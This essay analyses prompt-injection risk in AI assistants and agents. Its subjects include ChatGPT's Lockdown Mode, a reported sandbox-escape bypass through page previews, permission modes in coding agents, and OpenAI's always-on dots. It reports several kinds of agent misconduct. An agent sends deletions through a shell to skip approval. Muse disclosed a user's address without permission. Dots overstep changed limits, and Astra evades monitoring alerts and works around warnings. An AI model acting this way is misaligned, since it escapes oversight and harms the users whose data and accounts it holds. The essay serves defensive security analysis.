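Willison thought this was the right part to remove, because an assistant stays far more useful without it than without either of the others. He also liked that the limits are fixed rules, which an attacker can't persuade the model to ignore. But he concluded from the mode's existence that ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect data against a determined attacker. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's security chief, wrote that the mode was "not meant for everyone" and that its drawbacks were worth accepting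 for people at higher risk.

ChatGPT can't carry out the trip request in Lockdown Mode, because it can't browse live airline pages or use agent mode. Users can turn the mode off for a single chat, which makes it less inconvenient, but they will tend to do so for exactly the chats that combine a mailbox with the live web.

Lockdown Mode also has no effect on Codex's network access, although Codex now shares a desktop app with ChatGPT. Someone who turns the mode on and then switches to Codex could easily assume it still applies.

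On the same day as Lockdown Mode, OpenAI announced an "Elevated Risk" label for features whose dangers the industry can't yet fully control. Programmers see it, for example, when they give Codex internet access. The label gives customers information they would have trouble finding themselves, but they still have to decide what to do about it.

### Check Point's way around it

In November 2026 the security firm Check Point disclosed a flaw that let data leak from ChatGPT despite Lockdown Mode. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) explains that the flaw was in ChatGPT's web page previews, which run in a sandbox inside the app. Pop-up windows could escape the sandbox and its limits on outside connections. An attacker could start the leak with a malicious prompt, a customised version of ChatGPT or a shared chat, and in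 the desktop app the victim didn't have to click anything.

OpenAI fixed the flaw on 18 September, about seven weeks before Check Point published it. OpenAI made the repair on its own servers, according to TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment*. Check Point sells security products, so it has a reason to publicise such findings, but OpenAI's repair suggests the problem was real.

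Previews aren't on OpenAI's list of restricted features. Lockdown Mode blocks known routes one at a time, so a feature that nobody recognized as a route can defeat it. Microsoft had the same problem with Copilot. The mode is still worth having because an attacker has to find an unusual flaw when an ordinary web request might otherwise be enough. But OpenAI doesn't present it as a guarantee, and customers who handle very sensitive data shouldn't treat it as one.

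### Defaults for consumers, small firms and large organisations

Harmonic Security's *Securing ChatGPT Enterprise Guide* (April 2026) says that connected apps are off by default in ChatGPT Enterprise, the plan for large organisations, and on by default in ChatGPT Business. It advises Business customers to review the apps immediately. Harmonic sells tools for monitoring AI use, but OpenAI's documents mostly confirm the difference in defaults.

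According to OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps*, apps are on by default in Business. New apps are generally off by default in Enterprise and in Edu, the plan for schools and universities, but new workspaces on both plans now begin with a selected set of apps already on. If Harmonic's description was accurate in April, OpenAI has since loosened the default even for its largest customers.

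Setting an app to "On" allows employees to use it, but for most private services, ChatGPT cannot read an employee's data until that employee signs in. A personal account has no administrator, so the user installs and connects each app, as OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* explains.

| Setting | Personal accounts | Business | Enterprise and Edu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connected apps at the start | The user installs each one | On | A selected set on in new workspaces; other new apps generally off |
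| Who decides which apps people can use | The user | An administrator, for the whole company | An administrator, separately for each role |
| "Always allow" in approval prompts | Sometimes available | Not offered to employees | Not offered to employees or students |
| Central records of app activity | None | None | Available to eligible organisations |
| Lockdown Mode | Off; the user can turn it on | Off; the user can turn it on | Off; an administrator can assign it to a role |
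| Training models on data from apps | Possible if the user's training setting is on | Off | Off |

Google Drive offers the clearest comparison between plans. ChatGPT's tools for working with Drive files are on by default in Business and off by default in Enterprise and Edu. The tools are the same and work in all three plans, so technical need can't explain the difference.

Similarly, OpenAI lets individual subscribers use email triggers for Work tasks but keeps them off by default in Enterprise and Edu.

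Lockdown Mode's default restrictions on apps are stricter for smaller customers than for larger ones. It blocks apps that conflict with its protections on personal and Business accounts, but in centrally managed workspaces, apps keep working unless an administrator removes them. OpenAI leaves the administrator to judge which apps are safe. It advises against using untrusted apps in this mode, even to read data, presumably because a search request can carry private data to whoever runs the app. It also warns against changes that an outsider might be able to see, such as a comment on a public page.

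### Separate controls for reading and writing

An Enterprise administrator can control who may use an app (role access), what it may do, with separate lists for reading and writing (action controls), and when ChatGPT has to ask first (permissions). A company could let its purchasing team's assistant read mail but not send it, while the sales team's assistant does both. An attacker who hijacked the purchasing assistant could not then email a confidential bid to a competitor, no matter how persuasive the planted text was. The attacker might still find another way to get the bid out.

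This access can widen without further approval from an administrator. When an administrator allows all of an app's read and write actions, OpenAI also selects a setting that enables any action the app gains later. An app that can only draft invitations today might be able to send them next month. Administrators can change the setting if they know that it matters.

Enterprise administrators can also limit what the assistant enters into a tool. For example, they can let it send email only to company addresses, or search only messages from approved senders. The second rule would keep most strangers' email away from the model, which is close to the separation that Reddy and Gujral proposed for Copilot. ChatGPT receives the rules in advance, so it can explain a refusal and help the user change the request.

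For the trip request, somebody would first have to approve the hotel as a sender. This rule would be a nuisance for a travel agent, but an accountant who deals with the same twenty clients would hardly notice it.

These controls don't cover the whole merged product. OpenAI tells companies to treat Codex as a separate system with its own policies, because the rules for custom connectors in ChatGPT don't directly apply to Codex when programmers run it from a command line or code editor.

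### What permission modes change

Coding agents offer a simpler choice. The user picks a permission mode instead of setting rules for each app. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) measured what these modes actually change in 13 configurations of three agents: OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and the open-source OpenCode.

The researchers listed 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the project or reading a file of passwords. For each outcome, they looked for the smallest groups of participants that could cause it. A participant might be the assistant, the user or a second model that reviews requests. The group has one member if the assistant can delete the file by itself, and two if the user must also approve the deletion.

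The table leaves out the four Gemini configurations with a reviewing model.

| Agent and mode | Outcomes within reach | Assistant alone | Assistant plus a reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, Ask for approval | 597 | 318 | 279 |
| Codex, Approve for me | 597 | 318 | 279 |
| Codex, Full Access | 599 | 599 | 0 |
| OpenCode, Build | 537 | 537 | 0 |
| OpenCode, Plan | 537 | 537 | 0 |
| Gemini CLI, Default | 552 | 79 | 473 |
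| Gemini CLI, Auto-edit | 552 | 170 | 382 |
| Gemini CLI, Yolo | 552 | 545 | 7 |
| Gemini CLI, Plan | 76 | 69 | 7 |

Despite its name, "Full Access" mode adds only two outcomes to those Codex can bring about. But Codex no longer needs anyone's agreement in that mode, so the share of outcomes it can bring about alone rises from 53 percent to 100 percent.

An attacker who hijacks the assistant gets whatever the assistant can do alone. In the asking mode, 279 outcomes still depend on a second participant, while in Full Access none do. Codex can achieve almost everything on the list with the check in place, so a user who gives up the check gains speed and fewer interruptions but almost no new abilities. Demand for convenience therefore explains Full Access much better than technical need does.

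Other modes, by contrast, can have names that make them sound more restrictive than they are. OpenCode's Plan mode stops the main agent from using the ordinary file editor, but the agent can still change the same files with shell commands. Gemini CLI's Plan mode removes the shell, and the number of outcomes the agent can reach falls from 552 to 76.

Adding agents doesn't necessarily add a check either. When Codex starts a helper agent, the helper gets the same permissions as the main assistant, so two agents can now each cause the 318 outcomes alone. A helper reduces the danger only if the main assistant can't act without it.

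Chen and colleagues also found that an approval rule is weaker without a sandbox. Codex sends some deletion commands for approval, but its assistant could avoid this by running them through a permitted shell. The deletion then went ahead without review inside the project folder, though the sandbox still blocked it elsewhere. A similar trick in OpenCode worked outside the project too, because OpenCode has no such sandbox. The researchers reported both problems to the developers in September.

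These figures count possible outcomes and don't measure how often they happen or how much harm they do. Each outcome counts equally, so reading one minor file weighs as much as deleting a database. The researchers may also have missed some ways around the controls, in which case the real separation is weaker than they measured.

### How often people approve

Chen and colleagues count a user who must approve an action as a full participant, even if that user approves everything. They acknowledge this problem and cite Anthropic's March 2026 account of auto mode in Claude Code as evidence that people accept most permission prompts, but don't give the percentage.

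As with User Account Control in Windows Vista, a high approval rate leaves a lot of room for mistakes, even if it doesn't prove carelessness. Suppose a user approves nine prompts in ten without reading them and judges the tenth perfectly. A hijacked agent that needs one approval would succeed 90 percent of the time, although the system formally requires two participants.

The modes themselves may encourage people to turn prompts off. In Gemini CLI's default mode, 473 of the 552 outcomes (86 percent) require the user's approval. Someone who finds that tiring can switch to Auto-edit, but 69 percent still require approval. In Yolo mode, about 1 percent do. Some outcomes occur more often than others in real work, so the share of actions that cause a prompt could be quite different.

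Vendors have responded partly by asking users for confirmation less often. In its June white paper, OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT requires confirmation before any change in an outside service, though it also described settings that require fewer confirmations. By September, OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* described a default that approves low-risk actions automatically. It lists sending an email, editing a file and buying something among the actions that may need more review, so many changes probably still cause a prompt. Users of some personal accounts can also choose "Always allow" for an app, which stops the prompts for most of its later actions.

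Another response is to replace the person with a model. Codex's "Approve for me" mode sends the same 279 outcomes to a reviewing model called the Guardian. Gemini CLI has an optional reviewing model, and Claude Code's auto mode screens actions automatically. A model doesn't get bored, but it can make the same mistake every time an attacker repeats a trick, or decide differently on identical requests, as Jing found. Chen and colleagues found that the Guardian could bring about 134 of the 599 outcomes without the assistant, so an attacker who hijacked it could do more than get a request approved.

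Lockdown Mode takes a third approach, at least for code from Canvas. Users can ordinarily approve that code's access to the network, but they cannot in Lockdown Mode. OpenAI evidently prefers a firm limit to another approval prompt for the people it considers most at risk.

### Safety for paying customers, or controls that fit different needs?

One reading of these defaults is that vendors sell safety to the customers who pay most. Enterprise customers got Lockdown Mode almost four months before anyone with a personal account. Enterprise customers can also set permissions by role, restrict who the assistant can email, and in many cases review records of what apps did.

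Vendors may instead offer different controls because customers have different needs. A person with a private account has no departments, so role-based access would be useless to them. A bank, unlike a student planning a holiday, has to show regulators who read which file. A vendor might also reasonably charge more for features that require support staff.

Lockdown Mode fits the second reading better. OpenAI gives it to free users, which it wouldn't do if it only wanted to sell security as a premium feature. Codex is another counterexample because, according to Harmonic Security, by default it can edit only its working folder and search only stored copies of web pages. ChatGPT limits browsing in a similar way only if users turn on Lockdown Mode. OpenAI seems willing to make a restriction the default when it barely hinders the work.

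But different needs don't explain the email restrictions very well. A private user could also benefit from a rule that ChatGPT may write only to people in their address book, or read only messages from them. Such a rule needs no administrator, and OpenAI has already built the mechanism. To offer it to private users, OpenAI would have to make the rule easy to set up and answer questions from confused users, which may be why only Enterprise customers have been offered it. That work is probably modest compared with building the mechanism.

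The defaults for Business are even harder to explain by customers' security needs. A company with ten employees may hold medical or legal records, and it is less likely than a large company to have a security team that reviews each app. If OpenAI matched defaults to need, the small company would start with the stricter ones, but Business customers start with apps on and Enterprise customers start with most of them off.

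OpenAI probably chose each default to suit the people who would otherwise complain. A large company's security staff might refuse to buy a product that opens every connection on the first day. In a small company, nobody may know that apps need turning on, so employees would conclude that ChatGPT can't read their files. The motive is commercial, but the defaults also reflect what customers want, or at least what they notice.

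OpenAI could test cautious defaults without imposing Lockdown Mode on everyone. The mode already works for individual chats, so ChatGPT could turn it on whenever a user uploads a private document and offer to turn it off if the task needs the live web. This would take very little away from someone who wants a summary of a medical report, and would add one click for someone who asks whether a lease complies with a new law. If most users left the restriction on, that would be strong evidence that consumers will accept separation.

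## Always-on personal agents: OpenClaw, Muse and dots

An always-on agent keeps working after a conversation ends and can start tasks that nobody asked for. It needs lasting access to its owner's accounts because the owner isn't there to supply each file or login. OpenClaw, a free program that people run themselves, spread in early 2026. Meta released an agent called Muse that September, and OpenAI released its dots three weeks later.

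### OpenClaw had no vendor behind it

People install OpenClaw on their own computers and write to it through ordinary messaging apps. Many gave it access to their email, files and messaging accounts, so it could read an email from a stranger and then act almost anywhere its owner could. No large company encouraged them to do this or earned subscription revenue from it.

The user-demand explanation predicts this behaviour. Setting up OpenClaw took more effort than accepting a vendor's default, and owners could have granted it narrower access. Merged assistants with weak boundaries can therefore arise without commercial pressure, though that pressure may still have shaped the ones that companies sell.

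OpenClaw is weaker evidence that people accept the risks. Security researchers found installations that strangers could reach over the internet, probably because their owners had left them open by mistake. They also found malicious add-ons, which can misuse an agent's access without any prompt injection. The early users were probably more comfortable with unfinished software than most people are.

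The project's developers later tightened its security, but they can't repair a badly configured copy on somebody's home computer. When an agent runs in a vendor's cloud, the vendor can at least fix flaws on its own servers, as Microsoft could with EchoLeak.

### Muse and the home address

Meta released Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026. *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT* (Riley, 2026) reports that Muse runs on a dedicated computer in the cloud, and that Meta gives most of it away and sells subscriptions to heavier users. The app topped the download charts in its early days, according to *Meet OpenAI's "dots"* (Fried, 2026). Many people evidently wanted to try a personal agent, but Meta also launched Muse to a user base of several billion, and downloads don't show how many people kept using it.

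Muse once gave a user's home address to a person on Facebook Marketplace without permission and invited them over. TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026) doesn't mention a planted instruction, so Muse may have done this during an ordinary conversation about a sale.

Under Meta's own Rule of Two, an agent that negotiates a sale needs supervision, because it reads messages from strangers, has private information about its owner and can send replies. The dedicated computer keeps the agent away from the user's laptop, but it did not protect the address, which the agent already had.

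Muse needed the owner's address to sell furniture, because a seller usually has to tell the buyer where to collect the goods. That need doesn't explain why Muse could send the address without asking the owner, since asking would take one tap per sale.

Meta also tried using human contractors to handle some of Muse's calls, and ended the experiment after employees raised privacy concerns. A single persona can hide from users which programs and people handle their information.

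### What is inside a dot

OpenAI announced dots at its developer conference on 29 September 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* describes them as agents "built to handle everything". The user gives a dot a goal and says what it may do on its own. The dot then works in the background, reports back through ChatGPT, Slack or Teams, and often hands parts of the job to helper agents. Dots run on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released that month.

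Each dot has its own computer on OpenAI's servers. Voorhees (2026) describes it in *OpenAI's Dots* as a virtual Linux machine, and found that a new dot could access nothing else. As the user assigns tasks, the dot asks permission to use other tools. OpenAI's plugins can connect it to more than 4,000 apps, and the user can also let it work on their own Mac.

The last column below is an inference about what an attacker could reach by hijacking a dot, not counting the checks on the dot's actions.

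| Part of the dot | Where it is | What a hijacked dot could reach |
|---|---|---|
| Linux computer | OpenAI's servers | Files from the dot's own work |
| Browser | OpenAI's servers | Sites where the dot is still signed in |
| Connected apps | The user's real accounts | Whatever the user has authorised, such as a mailbox |
| Memory | Shared with ChatGPT | What ChatGPT has learned about the user |
| The user's Mac, if allowed | The user's desk | Files and apps on that Mac |

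The separate computer is an improvement on running an agent at home. If a dot downloads a malicious program, the program runs on a machine that holds none of the user's files, unless the dot has put some there. But most people's mail is stored on a mail provider's servers, so a dot with a connected mailbox can read it from any computer.

Since 2 December a dot has also been able to sign in to websites with the user's saved passwords. According to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), the user approves a login from the password manager 1Password, and OpenAI says the model never sees the password. The dot then stays signed in without further approval until the session expires, which can be weeks after the task is finished, depending on the site. Users can end this access early by clearing the browser's cookies.

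OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent with memory turned off, but a dot "starts with context from ChatGPT memory", according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*. Users currently can't view or delete individual dot memories, and turning off ChatGPT's memory stops the sharing but doesn't erase what the dot already has. If a stranger's email planted a false fact in that memory, such as a new bank account for the landlord, the user would have trouble finding it.

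### Reading first and acting later

When a dot has no assigned task, it looks through the user's apps for ways to help. OpenAI calls this proactive research and limits it to reading. TechSpot reports that a dot cannot then send messages, change anything in connected apps or control a browser. These limits remove the most obvious ways to send data out while the dot is reading the most mail from strangers.

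Under the restriction, the same dot reads and acts, but at different times, so whatever it has read can still influence what it proposes next. One early tester had forgotten to bill a publication, and his dot noticed, prepared the invoice and waited for approval before sending it. A fraudster might email a reminder about a bill that doesn't exist, hoping the dot will respond just as helpfully.

OpenAI has safeguards for that second stage. Users can write their own limits, which OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) calls Custom Rules. Purchases need the user's approval, and only the user can change passwords or transfer money. Actions that could affect an account or share information must first pass auto-review, in which a second model checks whether the user has authorised them. A monitoring system can also pause or stop the dot.

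OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how the company tested auto-review. OpenAI edited records of employees' dots at work so that an action became forbidden, for example by deleting the sentence in which the employee had allowed it. Auto-review generally caught the forbidden actions, but did slightly less well where the authorisation was ambiguous. Ambiguity is a particular problem for an agent that starts its own tasks, since there may be no request to compare the action with.

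OpenAI also fed dots misleading hints that encouraged unjustified actions, much like the fake bill. In 151 such tasks, it saw no misbehaviour.

Early users don't seem to have found the permission requests tiresome. Voorhees got several as he gave his dot more to do, and wrote that they felt natural and let him get comfortable with each extension of its access. He was describing his first few days, though, and a request to use a new tool is easier to judge than the hundredth request to send an email. Each approval also adds access, so the gradual process that reassures users can leave a dot with access to a great deal. A dot could counteract this by dropping connections it hasn't used for a month and asking again when it needs them.

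### Would several dots be separate?

Each person can have only one personal dot, though Fried reports that OpenAI eventually wants teams of dots to work together. Voorhees would like several now, mainly to separate work from private life and to follow large projects without mixing up the conversations. He gives two explanations for the limit, both unrelated to security. According to him, OpenAI replied that Astra is a strong enough generalist to make specialised agents unnecessary, but his own impression was that the company was being careful not to run out of servers.

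More dots would improve security only if they had different access. Suppose someone divides the trip request between a mail dot and a travel dot. There are at least three ways to set this up:

- Both dots share one memory and one set of connected apps. An attacker who hijacks either gets everything, so the division only tidies up the conversations.
- The mail dot has only the mailbox, and the travel dot has only the airline account and a card with a limit. They talk to each other in ordinary prose. A hijacked mail dot can't spend money, but it can pass the attacker's instructions along, as happened between agents in the tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues.
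- The access is the same as in the second arrangement, but the mail dot can send only a destination, dates and a budget. An attacker might still send the user to the wrong city, but could no longer tell the travel dot to do something unrelated.

Voorhees hopes for a head dot that coordinates the others and carries information between teams. That would be convenient, but the head dot would have access to everything the teams share, and an attacker would gain more from hijacking it than from hijacking any other dot.

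OpenAI is developing a stricter version for organisations. Riley describes specialist dots, each of which an employer sets up with its own identity and credentials for one defined job, such as procurement or processing invoices. An attacker who hijacked the invoice dot could misuse the invoice system but would not get access to an accountant's mailbox. The employer could also cancel that dot's credentials without locking out a person.

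Giving an agent its own identity also addresses part of Hardy's confused-deputy problem. OpenAI calls a personal dot "an extension of you", and when the dot acts through the user's login, a website may not be able to tell the two apart. Amazon blocked Muse from shopping, arguing in part that the agent did not identify itself properly. A shop or mail provider that could recognise an agent could give it fewer rights than its owner, for instance letting it fill a cart but not change the delivery address.

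Specialist dots begin as pilots in which OpenAI's engineers help define each job. OpenAI can't do that for every $20 subscriber, so cost is a fair explanation for offering them only to organisations. But many personal tasks are alike, so OpenAI could define a travel dot once, with a fixed set of permissions, and offer it to everybody.

### The race with Meta

Journalists such as Fried treated dots as a response to Muse, which Fried wrote had "gone viral and moved markets". But three weeks is too short to design a product like this, and OpenAI had been planning to combine its agents since at least January 2025, so the design can't have been a response to Muse. Muse may still have influenced the timing and the price.

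OpenAI included the first dot at no extra charge. According to Voorhees, it also temporarily exempted a dot's work from the subscription's usage limits, even though each dot occupies a computer and runs on an expensive model. Anderson's account of software markets predicts this behavior from a company that wants users before profits. Meta was moving in the opposite direction, from consumers toward businesses. On the day OpenAI announced dots, Meta connected Muse to tools that small businesses use.

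OpenAI then quickly opened dots to more people. At launch, Pro and Business Premium subscribers could use them, and large organisations could try them if an administrator turned them on. From 18 November, eligible large organisations had access unless an administrator opted out. On 2 December, OpenAI added Plus subscribers, who pay $20 a month (*Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*).

The November change is surprising because OpenAI generally keeps new apps off by default for its largest customers, yet it enabled an always-on agent by default after seven weeks. Administrators had advance notice, and each employee still has to create a dot and connect accounts. Even so, the change weakens the idea that large customers always get the stricter default. It is consistent with OpenAI wanting people to start using its product before they get used to a rival's.

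The day before OpenAI launched dots, it delayed a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of concerns that researchers had raised in testing. It launched dots on the older model. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said that Astra had become more persistent at finishing tasks, which the company had to balance against the risk of unauthorised actions. Persistence is much of what makes an always-on agent useful, so the delay had a commercial cost.

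### From 96.23 to 99.79 percent

The best argument for giving dots so much access is that GPT-6 Astra resists prompt injection much better than earlier models. OpenAI tested it with GPT-Red, a program that automatically searches for attacks. Indirect injections succeeded 0.21 percent of the time, about one-eighteenth of the 3.77 percent rate for its predecessor.

Even a small failure rate can matter if an attacker keeps trying. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* = 0.0021 and *n* = 100, this is about 19 percent.

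| Independent attempts | At least one success, at 3.77% each | At least one success, at 0.21% each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8% | 0.2% |
| 18 | 50% | 3.7% |
| 100 | 98% | 19% |
| 330 | Almost certain | 50% |

Real attempts aren't independent, however. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1 percent of attacks work 21 percent of the time and the rest never work. The average success rate is still 0.21 percent. An attacker who picks one attack at random and repeats it a hundred times has only about a 1 percent chance of success, because that attack probably never works, while one who tries a hundred different attacks has the full 19 percent chance. Once attackers find an attack that works, they can send it to other people and expect to succeed with about one in five, since everyone's agent runs on the same model.

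GPT-Red's attacks are also much better than a typical scam email, so an ordinary malicious message should fail more often than they did in the test. But OpenAI used GPT-Red to train Astra, which may have made the model especially good at resisting GPT-Red's style of attack, so the test may understate the risk from other styles.

A test by Gray Swan, an outside company that tests the security of AI systems, gives some support for that worry. It used 1,810 attacks on coding, tool use and computer use. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded against Astra 8.5 percent of the time, compared with 27.0 percent for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. If the attempts were independent, those figures would correspond to about 0.6 percent and 2.1 percent per attempt. By that estimate, Astra was only about 3.5 times better than its predecessor on Gray Swan's attacks, compared with about 18 times better on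 OpenAI's. The comparison is rough because the two tests cover different situations, but there is good reason to trust the smaller improvement more, since Gray Swan's attacks were less closely tied to Astra's training.

### What OpenAI's testers found in dots

OpenAI also tested dots themselves, because they receive new email all day. In each of the first test's 100 runs, it sent a dot 500 simulated emails, including 166 attacks that GPT-Red had written with realistic senders. The attacks were meant to make the dot reveal private information, forward mail or divert a payment. GPT-Red had information on which tools the dot had and when it was supposed to ask for confirmation. None of the 16,600 attack emails succeeded.

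In the second test, GPT-Red improved a single email over many rounds, using the dot's reactions as feedback. It made 2,638 valid attempts across 100 such series, and again none succeeded.

These are strong results. If we treat the 2,638 attempts as independent, the true success rate is probably below about 0.11 percent. But attempts within a series resemble each other, and if we count only the 100 series, up to about 3 percent of them could succeed without this test revealing it. An unusually large share of the mail in the first test, a third, was malicious. This may have made the dot more likely to detect attacks, and a single fake email among a month of real ones might be harder to notice. The second test partly addresses this concern because the dot never saw the earlier attacks.

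Human testers posed as coworkers, online marketplaces and other agents, and found weaknesses that the automated attacks had missed. Dots generally resisted hidden instructions and malicious attachments, and refused to send data from a company address to a Gmail address. But the testers found problems in how dots handled sensitive disclosures and asked for confirmation. OpenAI changed the confirmation rules, and the changes worked in the scenarios it retested, including some in which the user had told the dot never to ask permission.

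OpenAI acknowledges that known vulnerabilities remain. It launched anyway because the attacks typically needed a lot of preparation, plus either a very permissive user or advanced techniques across several apps, and were often hard to repeat. That is a reasonable judgment about ordinary criminals, but a company's competitor or a foreign intelligence service might well make the effort. Users may also be very permissive, since "handle my email however you like" is a natural thing to tell a personal assistant.

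### Mistakes without an attacker

An agent that resists prompt injection can still misunderstand its user. OpenAI tested its models in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions. It ran the tests with and without a policy that told the model when to ask for confirmation. The table shows how often each type of harmful outcome occurred.

| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
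|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any harmful outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Private data disclosed | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

The policy more than halved the older model's harmful outcomes but hardly changed Astra's overall rate, and it did not change how often Astra disclosed private data. The remaining disclosures probably happen because the model doesn't detect when it should ask first. OpenAI designed these tests to cause mistakes, so the rates in ordinary use should be lower. On a harder version of the tests, dots caused severe harm in 0.84 percent of cases.

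OpenAI also tested long sequences of tasks, which are normal for an always-on agent. It gave a dot a first task, then five or ten related ones, and then a final task, all in the same environment. What the dot was allowed to do often changed along the way without anybody saying so. The dot overstepped in 8.6 percent of the samples with five tasks in between and in 19.7 percent of those with ten. None of these cases was severe. OpenAI's examples are carrying information from one task into an unrelated one and editing a shared document.

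Dots did much better when somebody told them about a change of permission, handling all 17 such changes correctly in a different test. The trouble seems to come from having to remember and infer many different limits within one long-running context. If so, giving each task a fresh context with only the information it needs would help, whether or not an attacker is involved. It would also make a dot less pleasant to use, because the dot would no longer connect last week's conversation with today's problem by itself.

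### Do robust models make separation unnecessary?

A user might reasonably conclude that the danger is now too small to worry about. Suppose, with invented figures, that someone receives one serious attack a month and would lose $1,000 if it succeeded. The expected loss is about $450 a year at the older failure rate of 3.77 percent and about $25 a year at 0.21 percent. Very few people would give up much convenience to save $25 a year. A strict design such as CaMeL, which prevented GPT-5.5 from completing about a quarter of the tasks it could otherwise complete, would not be worthwhile for this person.

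The argument is sound if the number of attacks and the possible loss stay the same, but an always-on agent changes both. If an assistant that works only on request reads 20 emails a week, and a dot reads all 360 that arrive, the dot is exposed to 18 times as many attacks, which cancels the 18-fold improvement. The loss can also grow, because people connect more accounts to an agent they trust. OpenAI's decision to give dots the memory it had withheld from ChatGPT agent is an example of a vendor using better models to justify broader access, or at least of the two happening together.

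An average user's expected loss also leaves out the chance that many people lose at once. If an attack reached 10 million agents and worked on 0.21 percent of them, it would hijack 21,000. One of the rare attacks to which the model is especially vulnerable could hijack millions. The vendor runs the agents and can stop them all, so it could respond quickly, but an attack sent by email can reach everyone within minutes. Limiting what each agent can do would reduce the damage done before anyone noticed the attack.

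The other safeguards aren't a complete substitute, because several of them also depend on models. OpenAI found that Astra, when told to evade monitoring, sometimes avoided triggering the alert that summons the security team. In tests where a warning prohibited an action, Astra looked for a way around the warning roughly 15 to 19 percent of the time, down from 64 percent for the older model. These tests mostly involved low-stakes situations, and OpenAI ran them without its additional controls. The results still show why withholding access from an agent is safer than granting access and telling the agent not to use it.

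Better models therefore weaken the case for separation much more when it prevents useful work than when users hardly notice it. Users hardly notice read-only research, for example, because an agent that is only looking for ways to help doesn't need to send anything. They would also hardly notice logins that end with the task, which would need only an occasional extra approval. A hijacked dot would then have access to the airline's site, but not to every site its owner had used that month.
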